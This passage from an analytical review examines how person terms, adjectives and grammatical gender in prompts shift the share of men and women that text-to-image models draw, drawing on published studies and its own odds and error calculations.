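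This could happen in two ways. The person term might change the odds as much as it does in a bare prompt, but barely change the proportions of men and women because nearly everyone in the scene is already a man or nearly everyone is already a woman. Or the other words in the prompt might weaken the effect of the person term itself.

In GPT Image 1.5, replacing "a person" with "someone" divided the odds of an image showing a man by about 4.6. If the first possibility is right and the replacement has that effect in every scene, the male share should change roughly as follows.

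| Male share with "a person" | Male share with "someone" | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 3 |
| 95% | 80% | 15 |
| 80% | 46% | 34 |
| 50% | 18% | 32 |
| 20% | 5% | 15 |
| 5% | 1% | 4 |

Strong stereotypes alone would not hide an effect of this size. Suppose half the scenes produced 95% men with "a person" and the other half produced 5%. "Someone" would still lower the average male share by about 9 points. The fall would shrink to about 2 points only if the split were 99% and 1%. Unless nearly all the scenes were that one-sided, "someone" must have changed the odds less in the open-weight models than in GPT Image 1.5.

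The effect of the person term would be easiest to see in scenes with an even mix of men and women. An effect as strong as GPT's would reduce the number of men in 40 pictures of one such scene from about 20 to 7, which is large enough to notice. If the term made little difference even there, either the rest of the prompt weakened its effect or the models in those studies never responded strongly to it.

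Research on long prompts offers some support for the idea that context leaves fewer details open. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, wrote 1,000 prompts of 250 to 450 words. For each prompt in a sample of these, they made six images from the first sentence, six from the first three sentences and six from the whole text. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which can be read as the effective number of different images in a set. Longer versions gave less varied images in every model they tested. Even details that the text didn't specify, such as hairstyle and background composition, became more alike.

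The prompts in that experiment were far longer than a sentence about an everyday activity, and the score covers the whole picture rather than gender alone. Ruan and colleagues also argue theoretically that a more detailed prompt cannot increase the entropy (the unpredictability) of the images. But extra detail can increase the entropy of a single feature such as gender. If a model draws 99% men for "a person" but equal numbers of men and women for "a person in a library", the longer prompt makes gender less predictable.

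A model whose images vary little in gender for one phrase can still be sensitive to wording. GPT Image 1.5 drew almost only men for "a human being" but mostly women for another phrase. Likewise, a scene could produce nearly all men with one opening and a much more even mix with another. The results on long prompts make the context explanation more plausible but do not test it.

### Opposite shifts that cancel out

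The effect of "someone" may also depend on the scene. If the word produced more women in kitchens and more men in workshops, the two shifts could cancel out and leave an average deviation near zero. A user who asked for one of those scenes would still see a large change.

The results for individual scenes could rule this out, but an average across scenes can't. In scenes with equal numbers of men and women, an opening's deviations from the mean would have a standard deviation of about 7 points by chance alone. If "someone" also raised the male share by 20 points in half the scenes and lowered it by 20 in the other half, the standard deviation would be about 21. The average deviation would be zero in both cases, but with hundreds of scenes the two standard deviations would be easy to tell apart.

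Opposite effects cancelling out is a less likely explanation for Sood's result, because the basic request had no scene to vary. Effects could still have cancelled if the article's summary combines several synonyms, some of which raised the male share while others lowered it. But men were already an overwhelming majority at the start, so their share had very little room to rise.

### Differences between the models

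Balestri tested GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while Girrbach and colleagues tested the five open-weight models, so the published results cannot separate the effect of the scenes from differences between the models. To do that, a researcher would have to give the same model both bare phrases and scenes. This may no longer be possible with GPT Image 1.5, which was scheduled to be shut down, but anyone with copies of the open-weight models can still run Balestri's four prompts on them. If "someone" had a large effect on those models, the scenes would be the likely reason that Girrbach and colleagues saw so little.

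The contrast with Sood also involves two different OpenAI models, as well as ChatGPT's revision of prompts.

One reason models might differ comes from the theory behind verbalized sampling. Zhang and colleagues argue that the people who rate a model's answers prefer typical ones, even when other answers are just as good. They checked this in 6,874 pairs of text responses to the same prompts that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to give the higher score to the response to which an untuned language model assigned a higher probability.

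Training a model on such ratings exaggerates its existing preferences. If two answers are equally good, the theory gives:

odds after training = (odds before training)^γ, where γ > 1

Raising the odds to the power γ multiplies the log-odds by γ. If a picture of a man and a picture of a woman are equally good answers to "a person", a slight majority of men before this training becomes a larger one afterwards. The training also multiplies the differences in log-odds between phrases by γ. If γ were 5, an arbitrary value chosen for illustration, GPT Image 1.5's results could have come from an earlier model that drew 73% men for "a human being", 62% for "an individual", 53% for "a person" and 45% for "someone". Those differences are much smaller than GPT Image 1.5's, and the change from a male to a female majority is only a drop from 53% to 45%.

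In Harvard College's article, Sood also argues that the bias in the pictures is much stronger than one would expect from the training data. OpenAI and Google do not publish that data, so the comparison relies on a guess about what it contains. The formula comes from work on text, and nobody outside OpenAI can measure γ for its image models. Open-weight image models may also have had preference training, so such training may not clearly separate the two groups.

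Researchers could test this explanation in a current model. If preference training exaggerates small differences between phrases, and verbalized sampling partly undoes this, then "someone" and "a human being" should give more similar proportions of men under verbalized sampling than under a direct request. Researchers would also need to compare these results with those from the plain list, because any request for several different people could bring the two phrases closer to an even split.

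## How far other wording changes move different models

The open-weight models that Girrbach and colleagues tested drew similar mixes of men and women under all five openings. But in some open-weight models, adding one adjective changes the mix drastically, even when the adjective describes the picture rather than the person.

### One adjective and five hospital jobs

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) used six open-weight models to generate portraits of cardiologists, hospital directors, nurses, paramedics and surgeons. Each prompt requested a realistic, high-quality photograph, then either simply "a portrait of a surgeon" (or another job) or an "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral" portrait. They made 100 images for each combination of model, job and wording, 15,000 in all. They ran the models on their own computers so that no company's software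 could rewrite the prompts without their knowledge.

They also labelled every picture by hand and found no androgynous figures. They replaced 68 pictures that showed either both a man and a woman or nobody, too few to affect the percentages much.

Hand labelling matters here because DeepFace, which *Newer Is Not Fairer* relied on, probably mistook many female nurses for men. That paper reports 40% men among the nurses drawn by SDXL, but Vandewiele and colleagues found no men in 500 SDXL pictures of nurses. Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBias*, used a vision-language model as the labeller and found 99% women. The faces DeepFace labelled may have been unusually poor, because the study ran SDXL at half its normal width and height.

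The table below gives the lowest and highest male share across the five wordings. It leaves out nurses, because all six models drew only women for that job under every wording.

| Model | Cardiologist | Hospital director | Paramedic | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 43–96% | 2–41% | 0–37% | 5–67% |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 73–100% | 15–72% | 66–100% | 100% |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 74–100% | 72–97% | 99–100% | 100% |
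| Qwen-Image | 99–100% | 100% | 67–100% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 65–99% | 50–99% | 21–94% | 75–99% |
| SDXL | 79–98% | 74–97% | 20–82% | 90–100% |

These figures come from the counts in the paper's appendix. The paper's summary gives 90% as the highest share of men for Stable Diffusion 3.5's hospital directors, but the appendix lists 99 men out of 100, and only 99% fits the 49-point range in the summary. The appendix also mistakenly lists 94 men and 16 women in 100 pictures of the same model's "corporate" paramedics, so the true share of men was probably either 94% or 84%.

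Some of the spread is chance. If the adjective made no difference, the highest and lowest of five shares of men would still typically differ by about 12 points for a job near 50% men, and by less near 0% or 100%. Most of the ranges in the table are much wider. FLUX.1-dev drew 5 men in 100 "beautiful" portraits of surgeons and 67 in 100 "corporate" ones. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of men among paramedics rose from 21% for "beautiful" to 94% (or 84%) for "corporate". Qwen-Image's shares hardly changed, except for paramedics.

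### What each adjective did

The individual counts show which words caused the changes. These are the numbers of men in 100 pictures for some of the combinations with the largest changes.

| Model and job | No adjective | Neutral | Aesthetic | Beautiful | Corporate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, surgeon | 17 | 17 | 7 | 5 | 67 |
| FLUX.1-dev, cardiologist | 90 | 79 | 58 | 43 | 96 |
| HiDream, hospital director | 72 | 46 | 57 | 15 | 25 |
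| Stable Diffusion 3.5, paramedic | 79 | 79 | 67 | 21 | 94 or 84 |
| SDXL, paramedic | 82 | 70 | 69 | 20 | 72 |
| Qwen-Image, paramedic | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 100 |

Leaving nurses aside, adding "beautiful" lowered the number of men in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and job and raised it in none. In the other six, the model drew 100 men out of 100 both with and without the word.

"Corporate" had a much less consistent effect. Compared with no adjective, it lowered the male share in ten of the 24 combinations and raised it in seven. Vandewiele and colleagues conclude that it tends to favour men, and in FLUX.1-dev it did so for all four jobs. In SDXL, it reduced the number of men for all four jobs, from 363 to 335 out of 400, a drop that would rarely happen by chance. In HiDream, the share of men among hospital directors fell from 72% to 25%. "Corporate" does appear to favour men when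 compared only with "beautiful", and most of the large ranges come from that comparison.

So the same word can shift different models in opposite directions. This may be because "corporate portrait" suggests a particular kind of picture, such as a staff photograph from a company website, and the models learned from different collections of such pictures.

The word "neutral" lowered the male share in nine combinations, raised it by one point in one, and left 14 unchanged. The largest change was again among HiDream's directors, who went from 72% men to 46%. A drop that large would be unlikely to occur by chance, even as the largest of 24 comparisons. Across all six models, the male share for hospital directors fell from 79% to about 70%. Most of the other changes were small, and several could easily be noise.

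"Neutral" may describe a plain background or a calm expression. Nothing suggests that the word acted as a request for gender balance, and it did not generally produce balance. For example, FLUX.1-dev's paramedics were 2% men with the word and 4% without it. An auditor who added "neutral" to a prompt to try to remove associations would need to measure the effect of that word too.

### Strong defaults can hide the effect of a word

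Vandewiele and colleagues describe Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage as almost insensitive to the adjectives and FLUX.1-dev as highly sensitive. This fairly describes what a user would see. But ranking the models by the width of their ranges can be misleading because, as with Gemini, small ranges in percentage points can correspond to large changes in the odds.

In FLUX.1-dev, the word "beautiful" cut the share of men by 47 points for cardiologists (90% to 43%) but by only 18 points for hospital directors (20% to 2%). The odds of a man fell by a factor of about 12 in both jobs, so the word may well have had an equally strong effect on each. The estimate for directors is rough, though, because it depends on two pictures of men.

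The same calculation makes Qwen-Image look much less rigid. For paramedics, adding "beautiful" reduced the number of men in 100 images from 100 to 67. The true share of men without the adjective could have been as low as about 97%, since that share would still occasionally produce 100 men in 100 images. Even then, "beautiful" would have reduced the odds of a man from about 32 to 1 to about 2 to 1, a factor of 16. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the same word divided the odds for paramedics by 14. Qwen-Image therefore seems to respond to "beautiful" about as strongly as Stable Diffusion 3.5 does, at least for this job. HunyuanImage is also sensitive to wording, as the share of men among its directors fell from 97% to 72%.

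A simple model helps to explain the nurses:

odds of a man = (odds set by the job) × (factor for the adjective)

In FLUX.1-dev, the odds of a male surgeon were about 39 times as high with "corporate" in the prompt as with "beautiful". If the same change of adjective had the same effect on nurses, and the model drew one male nurse in 10,000 "beautiful" portraits, it would draw one in about 260 "corporate" portraits. In a test with 100 images per word, researchers would record 0% men for both words about two times out of three.

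If the model instead started at one man in 1,000, "corporate" would raise the share to nearly 4%, and 100 pictures would almost certainly include at least one man. The zeros therefore mean that the default is extremely strong, or that the adjectives change the gender of nurses less than that of surgeons, or both, but we can't tell which from these results.

It is much easier to show that wording has little effect when the male share isn't already close to 0% or 100%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew 79 male paramedics out of 100 both with no adjective and with "neutral". The share could have risen or fallen, so this is decent evidence that "neutral" has little effect on that job in that model, although a real difference of ten points could have gone unnoticed with this many pictures.

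Explicitly asking for diversity can change a default that looks absolute in a small sample. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary prompts with prompts that made this request. For nurses, Google's Imagen 4.0 drew only women under the ordinary prompt and 40% women when asked for diversity. With ten pictures per condition, the 40% is very uncertain, but the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

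In the same test, nurses stayed at 100% women in images from both FLUX.1-dev and SDXL Turbo, a faster relative of SDXL. SDXL Turbo's athletes, however, went from all men to all women. This makes its result for nurses hard to interpret, because if asking for diversity mainly pushed the model towards women, the share of women among nurses was already as high as it could be.

A stronger test is to state the gender in the prompt, as in "a male nurse". Kolli and colleagues included gender words in some prompts, and the pictures matched them at least 99% of the time in all four models they tested. But they built these prompts from the traits that were already most common for each job, as in "a female flight attendant", so the models mostly had to follow their defaults. TU Darmstadt's *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes*, a university summary of a study in several languages,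 provides better evidence. In that study, explicitly feminine job titles produced almost only images of women, and the jobs included some that models usually depict with men.

### Naming a job or describing it

Midjourney, a commercial generator, also depicts women more often when a prompt describes a job without naming it. Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026), in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, tested this with 67 occupations. For each, they made one picture from a prompt naming the job, such as "portrait of a doctor", and one from a prompt describing it, such as "someone who helps people in hospital".

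Midjourney drew 55 men, 11 women and one person of unclear gender from the names. From the descriptions, it drew 44 men, 22 women and one person of unclear gender. The share of men among all 67 people fell 16.4 points, from 82.1% to 65.7%.

Because both prompts cover the same jobs, the uncertainty depends on the jobs whose gender changed. Thirteen went from a man to a woman and two went the other way. If *b* = 13, *c* = 2 and *n* = 67, then:

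difference = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = 11 / 67 = 16.4 points

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = 5.4 points

This gives a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 27 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Its direction is fairly secure, because the split of 13 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time if names and descriptions were equally likely to produce a man.

The effect within a given job could also be larger than 16 points, since many of the 67 jobs may have defaults too strong for the style of prompt to change. If the style of prompt changes the odds by the same factor in every job, the best estimate of that factor is 13 / 2, or 6.5. But the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to nearly 60, so the size of the factor is almost unknown.

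One picture per prompt is even weaker evidence about any particular occupation. The astronaut and the firefighter both changed from a man to a woman, but if Midjourney drew men 80% of the time for a job under both prompts, the two pictures would still differ in gender 32% of the time. Kamali and colleagues did not record which version of Midjourney made these pictures, and the published dataset does not include the pictures, so nobody else can check the labels or repeat the test exactly.

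Although the example description begins with "someone", the two prompts differ in too many other ways to connect this result with Balestri's. The description drops the word "portrait" and is vaguer. A person who helps people in hospital could be a doctor but could just as well be a nurse, whom Midjourney drew as a woman. Some of the extra women may be there because Midjourney drew a different job.

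*Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison on a much larger scale. It used prompts that named 150 occupations and prompts that described them instead, such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession", with 100 pictures per prompt in five models and nine languages. The descriptions did little to reduce gender bias, and their pictures matched the prompts less well.

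Their bias score measures how far each prompt's result is from an even split, averaged over all prompts:

score = average of |male share − 50%|

The score ignores direction, so it would stay the same if rewording changed a job from 80% men to 80% women. Wording can therefore have a large effect even when the score changes little, and a study of wording also needs the male share for each prompt. In one pair of images from Friedrich and colleagues, English "doctor" and German "Doktor", used with the same model and starting noise, gave nearly identical pictures of people of different apparent gender.

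*Newer Is Not Fairer* also varied the wording around job names, using five templates that included "a person working as a" followed by the job. The standard deviation of the male share across templates was typically 9.6 points in the oldest of four Stable Diffusion models and 13.3 in the newest. With only 20 pictures per template, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of up to about 9 points. Wording probably had a real effect in the newest model, but an effect is hard to see in the oldest. The paper doesn't report results for each template, so it doesn't show what adding "a person" did.

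### Adjectives and person terms

"Beautiful" and "corporate" do not state a gender, but most English speakers could guess which gender each might suggest. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) found similar associations by using software to search for prompts that shift the gender of the people shown. Details such as "pink" made a figure more likely to be female. These words also change what the user is asking for. A corporate portrait should have different clothes and lighting from a beautiful one, and those may be associated with a gender.

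Changing only the term for a person, such as "someone" or "a human being", moved the male share by 72 percentage points in GPT Image 1.5 and by 13 in Gemini. The hospital results make such shifts less surprising, since they show that a word can change the gender of the people in an image without mentioning gender. They don't show that near-synonyms for "person" can do the same.

Grammar slightly narrows the gap between the two kinds of word. In "a beautiful portrait of a surgeon", "beautiful" describes the portrait, and a careful photographer would take the phrase as a request for a good picture of whichever surgeon was available. The models treated the word as though it also described the surgeon, so a phrase's literal meaning doesn't reliably predict its effect.

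A closer parallel to a change of person term might be a change from "photo" to "portrait", since neither word has an obvious gender. With "a photo of a paramedic" and versions that added a place or an activity, Kolli and colleagues got 93% men from FLUX.1. Vandewiele and colleagues got 4% from FLUX.1-dev with "a portrait of a paramedic". The results for the other models that both teams tested were much closer:

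| Model | Male paramedics, Kolli and colleagues | Male paramedics, Vandewiele and colleagues (no adjective) |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 93% | 4% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 100% |
| SDXL | 89% | 82% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 97% | 79% |

The 89-point gap is larger than any the adjectives produced, but the wording may not have caused it. The teams used different settings and possibly different versions of FLUX.1, and Kolli and colleagues added a list of things for the models to avoid. Running both prompts on FLUX.1-dev with the same settings would show whether the wording caused the gap.

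Kolli and colleagues also report that 93% of the links between jobs and visual traits stayed stable when they paraphrased the prompts or changed the place or activity. This result provides very little evidence about whether paraphrases change the male share. Their test counted a trait as stable unless it found a significant change, and the average trait appeared in only 1.2% of the pictures, so a trait that rare will nearly always pass. The 93% also combines gender with hats, tools, camera angles and many other things.

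None of these studies compared "someone" with "a person" while keeping everything else unchanged, so they can't be used to determine whether Balestri's result extends to other models or to predict which ones would show it. "Corporate" had opposite effects in FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, so "someone" may not favour women in every model. Qwen-Image seems to vary the least of the six models in the gender of the hospital staff it draws, but it might shift a great deal between person terms if its default for "person" alone is closer to an even split.

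## Whether words for an unspecified person carry learned gender associations

The hospital portraits suggest that image models link "beautiful" with women, even when the word describes the picture rather than the person. The models presumably learned this link from captions, and they could have learned similar links for "someone" and "a human being", although neither phrase describes what a person is like.

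### What the hypothesis claims

The learned-association hypothesis is that the two phrases appeared in different contexts in a model's training data. If captions with "someone" accompanied pictures of women more often than captions with "a human being" did, the model would learn to draw women more often for "someone". The association could also come from text alone. A text encoder trained on written sentences might represent "someone" as more like "woman" because writers use the two words in similar contexts.

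In log-odds, the hypothesis looks like this:

log-odds of a man = *b* + *c* + *a*(*w*)

Here *b* is the model's general leaning, *c* is the effect of the rest of the prompt, and *a*(*w*) is the association the model learned for the person term *w*. Replacing "a human being" with "someone" changes only *a*. The hypothesis is therefore that the difference in *a* came from the training data and stays about the same in other sentences.

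Balestri attributes GPT Image 1.5's result for "someone" to "female-coded associations within its latent space". A latent space is the system of internal numbers in which a model represents words and images, with similar things close together. Balestri had no access to this model's latent space. Counts of faces reflect the whole system, so the difference could have come from the text encoder, the part that makes the image, later training on people's preferences, or a hidden step that rewrites the prompt.

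The counts also don't establish Balestri's description of GPT's broader default as male and "someone" as the exception. Only the sum of *b* and *a* affects the pictures, so adding 1 to *b* and subtracting 1 from every *a* would leave them unchanged. GPT could equally well have no general leaning and strong male associations for "a human being" and "an individual". A prompt with no person term, such as "a portrait", wouldn't show which explanation is right, because "portrait" has associations too.

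### Older evidence that "person" leans towards men

Linguists call a word unmarked if it is the ordinary form and marked if it singles out a special case, as "lioness" does beside "lion". Many scholars have argued that English speakers treat men as the unmarked kind of person. If the training data reflect this habit, image models should learn to associate words for people in general more with men than with women.

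Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, looked for this gender association in text alone. They used word embeddings, in which an algorithm gives each word a list of numbers (here 300) computed from the words that appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. "Scientist" scores 0.77 with "researcher" but only 0.20 with "smart".

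The embeddings came from a 2017 crawl of the web containing more than 630 billion words. Bailey and colleagues compared 30 words for people with 36 words for men and 38 words for women. The words for people had an average similarity of 0.16 with the men's words and 0.14 with the women's, a difference of about half a standard deviation. A second set of embeddings, made with a different algorithm, gave 0.19 and 0.15. The difference remained when they removed words such as "he" and "man", which some writers use for people of any gender. The men's words were not significantly more frequent in the crawl, so the difference can't be due to the web mentioning men more often.

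The paper's *Supplementary online materials* list "someone", "person", "individual" and "human" among the 30 words for people. The result is an average across all 30, so it doesn't test Balestri's phrases individually. Bailey and colleagues repeated the analysis 30 times, leaving out a different word each time, and found similar results, so no single word creates the lean. But the reported standard error implies that the difference between the two similarities varied a good deal from word to word. If the variation followed a bell curve, about a fifth of the 30 words would be closer to the women's words, and "someone" could be one of them.

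Another part of the study suggests how that might happen. Bailey and colleagues found that words for women were closer to verbs that earlier research had linked to women, such as "kiss" and "adore", than to verbs it had linked to men, such as "appoint" and "kill". Words for men showed no reliable difference. If people often write "someone" in sentences about love, its embedding might be closer to the words for women. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check because the embeddings are public.

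CLIP, which supplied the text encoder for many early image generators, learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web. It places images and text in the same embedding space, so a researcher can measure which of several captions is closest to a photograph.

In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested whether CLIP associates the word "person" with one gender more than the other. They used FairFace, a set of 86,744 labelled photographs of people. They balanced the numbers of men and women by discarding surplus photographs at random, and averaged the results over 10,000 random selections. For each photograph, CLIP ranked "a photo of a person" against captions that named a gender. The "person" caption ranked first for 26.7% of the men and 15.2% of the women, so about 64% of the photographs it matched best showed men. For most photographs of either gender,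 a caption that named a gender ranked first.

The gap was much larger for race than for gender. CLIP preferred "person" to any caption naming a race for 47.9% of the white people, but for less than 17% of the people in every other group. These percentages depend on the photographs. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) reports a similar test on three datasets, in which CLIP preferred the caption that named no race for 51%, 54% and 33% of the white faces. The gender gap might vary as much across datasets.

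The CLIP test matched words to a picture. In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) tested the reverse, making pictures from words, with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They made 50 pictures from "a front-facing photo of a person" and 50 each from versions of the prompt that specified a man, a woman or a person of nonbinary gender. They used CLIP to compare every "person" picture with every picture in the other sets. The average similarity was 0.64 with the men, 0.59 with the women and 0.41 with the people of nonbinary gender.

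The University of Washington's press release (2023) gives the 0.64 but not the 0.59, which makes the lean towards men look stronger than it was. There were exceptions, such as pictures of "a person from Egypt", which were more similar to pictures of Egyptian women (0.61) than of Egyptian men (0.44). Ghosh and Caliskan chose not to label anyone's gender from appearance, so readers cannot convert their scores into the share of pictures that show men. They acknowledge that CLIP's own biases could affect the scores.

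However, in the small test of the one-word prompt "person" from the same year, Stable Diffusion produced 66% women. The two tests used different prompts and perhaps different model versions, but together their results make it hard to say that Stable Diffusion had a male default for "person".

### A male lean in the data and a female default in Gemini

Women appeared in 99% of Gemini's pictures of "a person". If Gemini was trained on web data that leans male, something else outweighed that lean. Google may have selected different pictures for training, or tuned the model afterwards in a way that favoured women. Gemini would have a low *b* in the formula.

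This doesn't refute the learned-association hypothesis, which concerns differences between person terms, not a model's default gender. Gemini could lean strongly towards women overall and still draw more men for "a human being" than for "someone", as DeepFace's labels suggest it does. The three older studies barely test the hypothesis because they don't compare person terms. One averages its results across 30 words and the other two use only "person". Even a strong male lean for "person" wouldn't show whether "someone" has a weaker one.

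Ghosh, quoted by the University of Washington, attributes the link between "person" and "man" to the "societal interchangeability of those terms over generations". That may well be right for "person", but it doesn't obviously explain why "a human being" leaned further towards men than "a person" did in GPT.

### How well captions predict pictures

The hypothesis needs evidence that what a word appears with in captions affects who appears in generated images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides some. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million web images and their captions. The researchers used software to find and label about 200 million people in it, of whom 42% appeared to be men and 35% women. The gender of most of the others was unclear.

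They then took thousands of words for social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the images whose captions contained it, kept those showing only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. They also generated up to 100 usable pictures for each word with two early versions of Stable Diffusion, which were trained on a larger collection of the same kind. In a linear fit, the share of women in the captioned images explained about 64% of the variation in the share of women in the generated pictures.

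That is good evidence that ordinary co-occurrence matters, but the prediction for any one word can still be far off. When a fit explains 64% of the variance, its typical error is 0.6 times the standard deviation among the words. If the standard deviation in the share of women were 30 percentage points, the prediction for one word would typically be off by 18 points. A fit that distinguishes sailors from nurses could easily fail to distinguish "a person" from "an individual".

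The fit is also only a correlation. A stereotype about sailors appears in captions, in novels and in the real workforce, and a model could learn it from sources other than the captions that contain the word. To show that captions cause the effect, researchers would have to change them and retrain a model.

### Nouns whose grammar conflicts with the stereotype

*Beyond Content* (Saeed, Raza and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a word's grammatical gender, which often has little to do with its meaning, affects the gender of people in generated images. The French word for a sentry, *une sentinelle*, is feminine even though people tend to imagine a man. If models respond to grammatical gender as well as meaning, the French prompt should produce more women than the English one.

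The researchers collected 40 nouns with this kind of conflict in each of five languages: French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. Of the 200, 111 were feminine nouns for ideas people associate with men, and the other 89 were masculine nouns for ideas people associate with women. At least three of five annotators had to agree on the stereotype. The researchers translated each noun into English and Chinese, whose nouns have no grammatical gender, and put it into four sentence templates. One template was for a photo of the face of "a single human representing" the noun at work.

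DALL·E 3, Ideogram 3 and Flux 1.1 Pro produced 28,800 images. Three vision-language models labelled the gender in each image, and at least two labels had to match. The table averages the male share across the 15 combinations of language and image model.

| Kind of noun | English prompt | Chinese prompt | Prompt in the noun's own language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine noun, feminine stereotype | 23% men | 32% men | 74% men |
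| Feminine noun, masculine stereotype | 65% men | 80% men | 62% men |

Masculine nouns raised the male share above the figure for English prompts in all 15 combinations, by an average of 51 percentage points. Feminine nouns raised the share of women by only 3 points. This rise appears to be 10 points in the paper's summary because the summary gives 28% women for the English prompts, but the detailed results average 35%.

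The average for feminine nouns also combines opposite results. Compared with English, the share of women rose in seven combinations, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. In Flux, French feminine nouns raised the share from 15% to 53%. In DALL·E 3, German feminine nouns lowered it from 53% to 25%, and it fell in the other four languages too. Saeed and colleagues suggest that developers may have reduced bias more in English than in other languages, which would make the English prompts a poor baseline. The comparison with Chinese fits this explanation, since the share of women was 18 percentage points higher with feminine nouns than with the Chinese prompts, but the researchers acknowledge that their data can't prove it.

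This study comes close to testing the effect of word form because its English and French prompts are meant to ask for the same thing, just as "someone" is meant to ask for the same thing as "a human being". But switching languages changes much more than grammatical gender.

In their own languages, masculine and feminine nouns both produced mostly men, and the gap between them was only 12 points. At least two explanations fit this result. Switching from English may have raised the male share equally for all nouns, while grammar added a fixed amount for masculine nouns and subtracted the same amount for feminine ones. The changes of +51 points for masculine nouns and −3 for feminine ones would then imply a general rise of 24 points and a grammar effect of 27 points in each direction. Alternatively, the models may have understood these unusual nouns poorly and drawn about 68% men whatever the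 noun meant, with grammar shifting that share by only 6 points each way.

The Chinese results are some evidence against the second account. The stereotypes still appeared with Chinese prompts, with a gap of 48 points between the two kinds of noun, so a prompt doesn't lose its meaning just because it is in another language. But a translator may have replaced a rare German or Italian noun with a common Chinese one that the models handled better.

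Some translations also change the meaning. English "tomboy" always means a girl, but the German *Wildfang* can mean a wild child of either sex. The French *commérage* means a piece of gossip, not the person who spreads it. If the English word implies a woman and the original doesn't, the English prompt will produce fewer men for reasons unrelated to grammar.

In the French template, the article, the adjective and two participles agree with the noun, so a feminine prompt contains several feminine forms. The template also ends with *un humain* ("a human"), which is masculine in both the masculine and feminine prompts. The measured effect therefore reflects the whole sentence, not just the noun.

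How well the models handle a language probably matters as well. Masculine nouns raised the male share by about 56 points in French, Spanish and German but by 44 in Italian and Russian, for which the models presumably had less training text. However, each language had its own list of nouns, which could explain the difference. The masculine nouns also differed in subject from the feminine ones, with over half describing personal traits, while nearly half of the feminine nouns were occupations. When Saeed and colleagues compared nouns within the same subject, masculine nouns still raised the male share.

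A test within one language would avoid most of these problems. In German, *die Person* is feminine, *der Mensch* ("human being") is masculine, and *das Individuum* is neuter. In French, *une personne* is feminine, while *un individu* and *un être humain* are masculine. If grammatical gender shapes the pictures, *une personne* should produce more women than *un individu*. No published study seems to have reported this comparison.

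### Measuring an association in the text encoder

With an open-weight model, researchers can measure associations without making any pictures. They run a phrase through the text encoder, which returns a vector (a list of numbers), and compare it with the vectors for "woman" and "man":

*s*(*w*) = cos(*w*, woman) − cos(*w*, man)

A positive score means that the phrase is closer to "woman" than to "man". Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two: "woman" is (0.6, 0.8), "man" is (0.8, 0.6) and "someone" is (0.28, 0.96). All the vectors here have length 1, apart from rounding, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For "someone" and "woman", it is 0.28 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.8 ≈ 0.94.

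| Phrase | Invented vector | Similarity to "woman" | Similarity to "man" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| someone | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 | 0.80 | +0.14 |
| a human being | (0.92, 0.38) | 0.86 | 0.97 | −0.11 |

In this example, "someone" leans towards "woman" and "a human being" towards "man". The difference of 0.25 between their scores is more informative than either score alone, because "woman" and "man" also differ in ways unrelated to gender that can raise or lower every phrase's score. For instance, people also use "man" as an exclamation.

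Researchers can also use pictures in place of the two words. For CLIP, Girrbach and colleagues scored each category by taking its average similarity to photographs of women, subtracting its average similarity to photographs of men, and dividing by the standard deviation of the similarities. In one CLIP model, the female share in the captions explained 57% to 71% of the variation in these scores, depending on the set of photographs.

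A generator could still draw more men for the phrase with the higher score. In a model with a separate encoder and no rewriting, wording can affect the image only through the encoder's output, but the effect may come from a part of that output that the score doesn't measure. For example, the vectors for "a human being" and "someone" might differ mainly in formality. If the image-making part had learned to associate formal language with pictures of men, it would draw a larger share of men for "a human being" even if the two phrases had the same score.

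Conversely, a small lean towards "woman" in the vectors may not affect the images, because the image-making part learns for itself which features of the vectors matter. Many generators also receive a separate vector for each token, whereas the score normally uses one vector for the whole phrase. There is no general rule for converting a difference of 0.25, or the 0.02 that Bailey and colleagues found, into a percentage of men in the images. Each generator would need its own conversion, worked out from the images it produces.

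### Other reasons for the difference between phrases

"A human being" may suggest a type of picture more than a gender. Writers often use the phrase for the species, as in textbooks or museum displays. If the pictures there more often show a man as the standard specimen, a model that imitates them will draw more men. "Someone" might instead suggest a casual snapshot. The gender association would still be learned, but only through the type of picture. Balestri's published images could provide some evidence. Specimen-like pictures might have plainer backgrounds and clothing, or bare shoulders, and a viewer could compare only the images of men to see whether these features are more common under "a human being".

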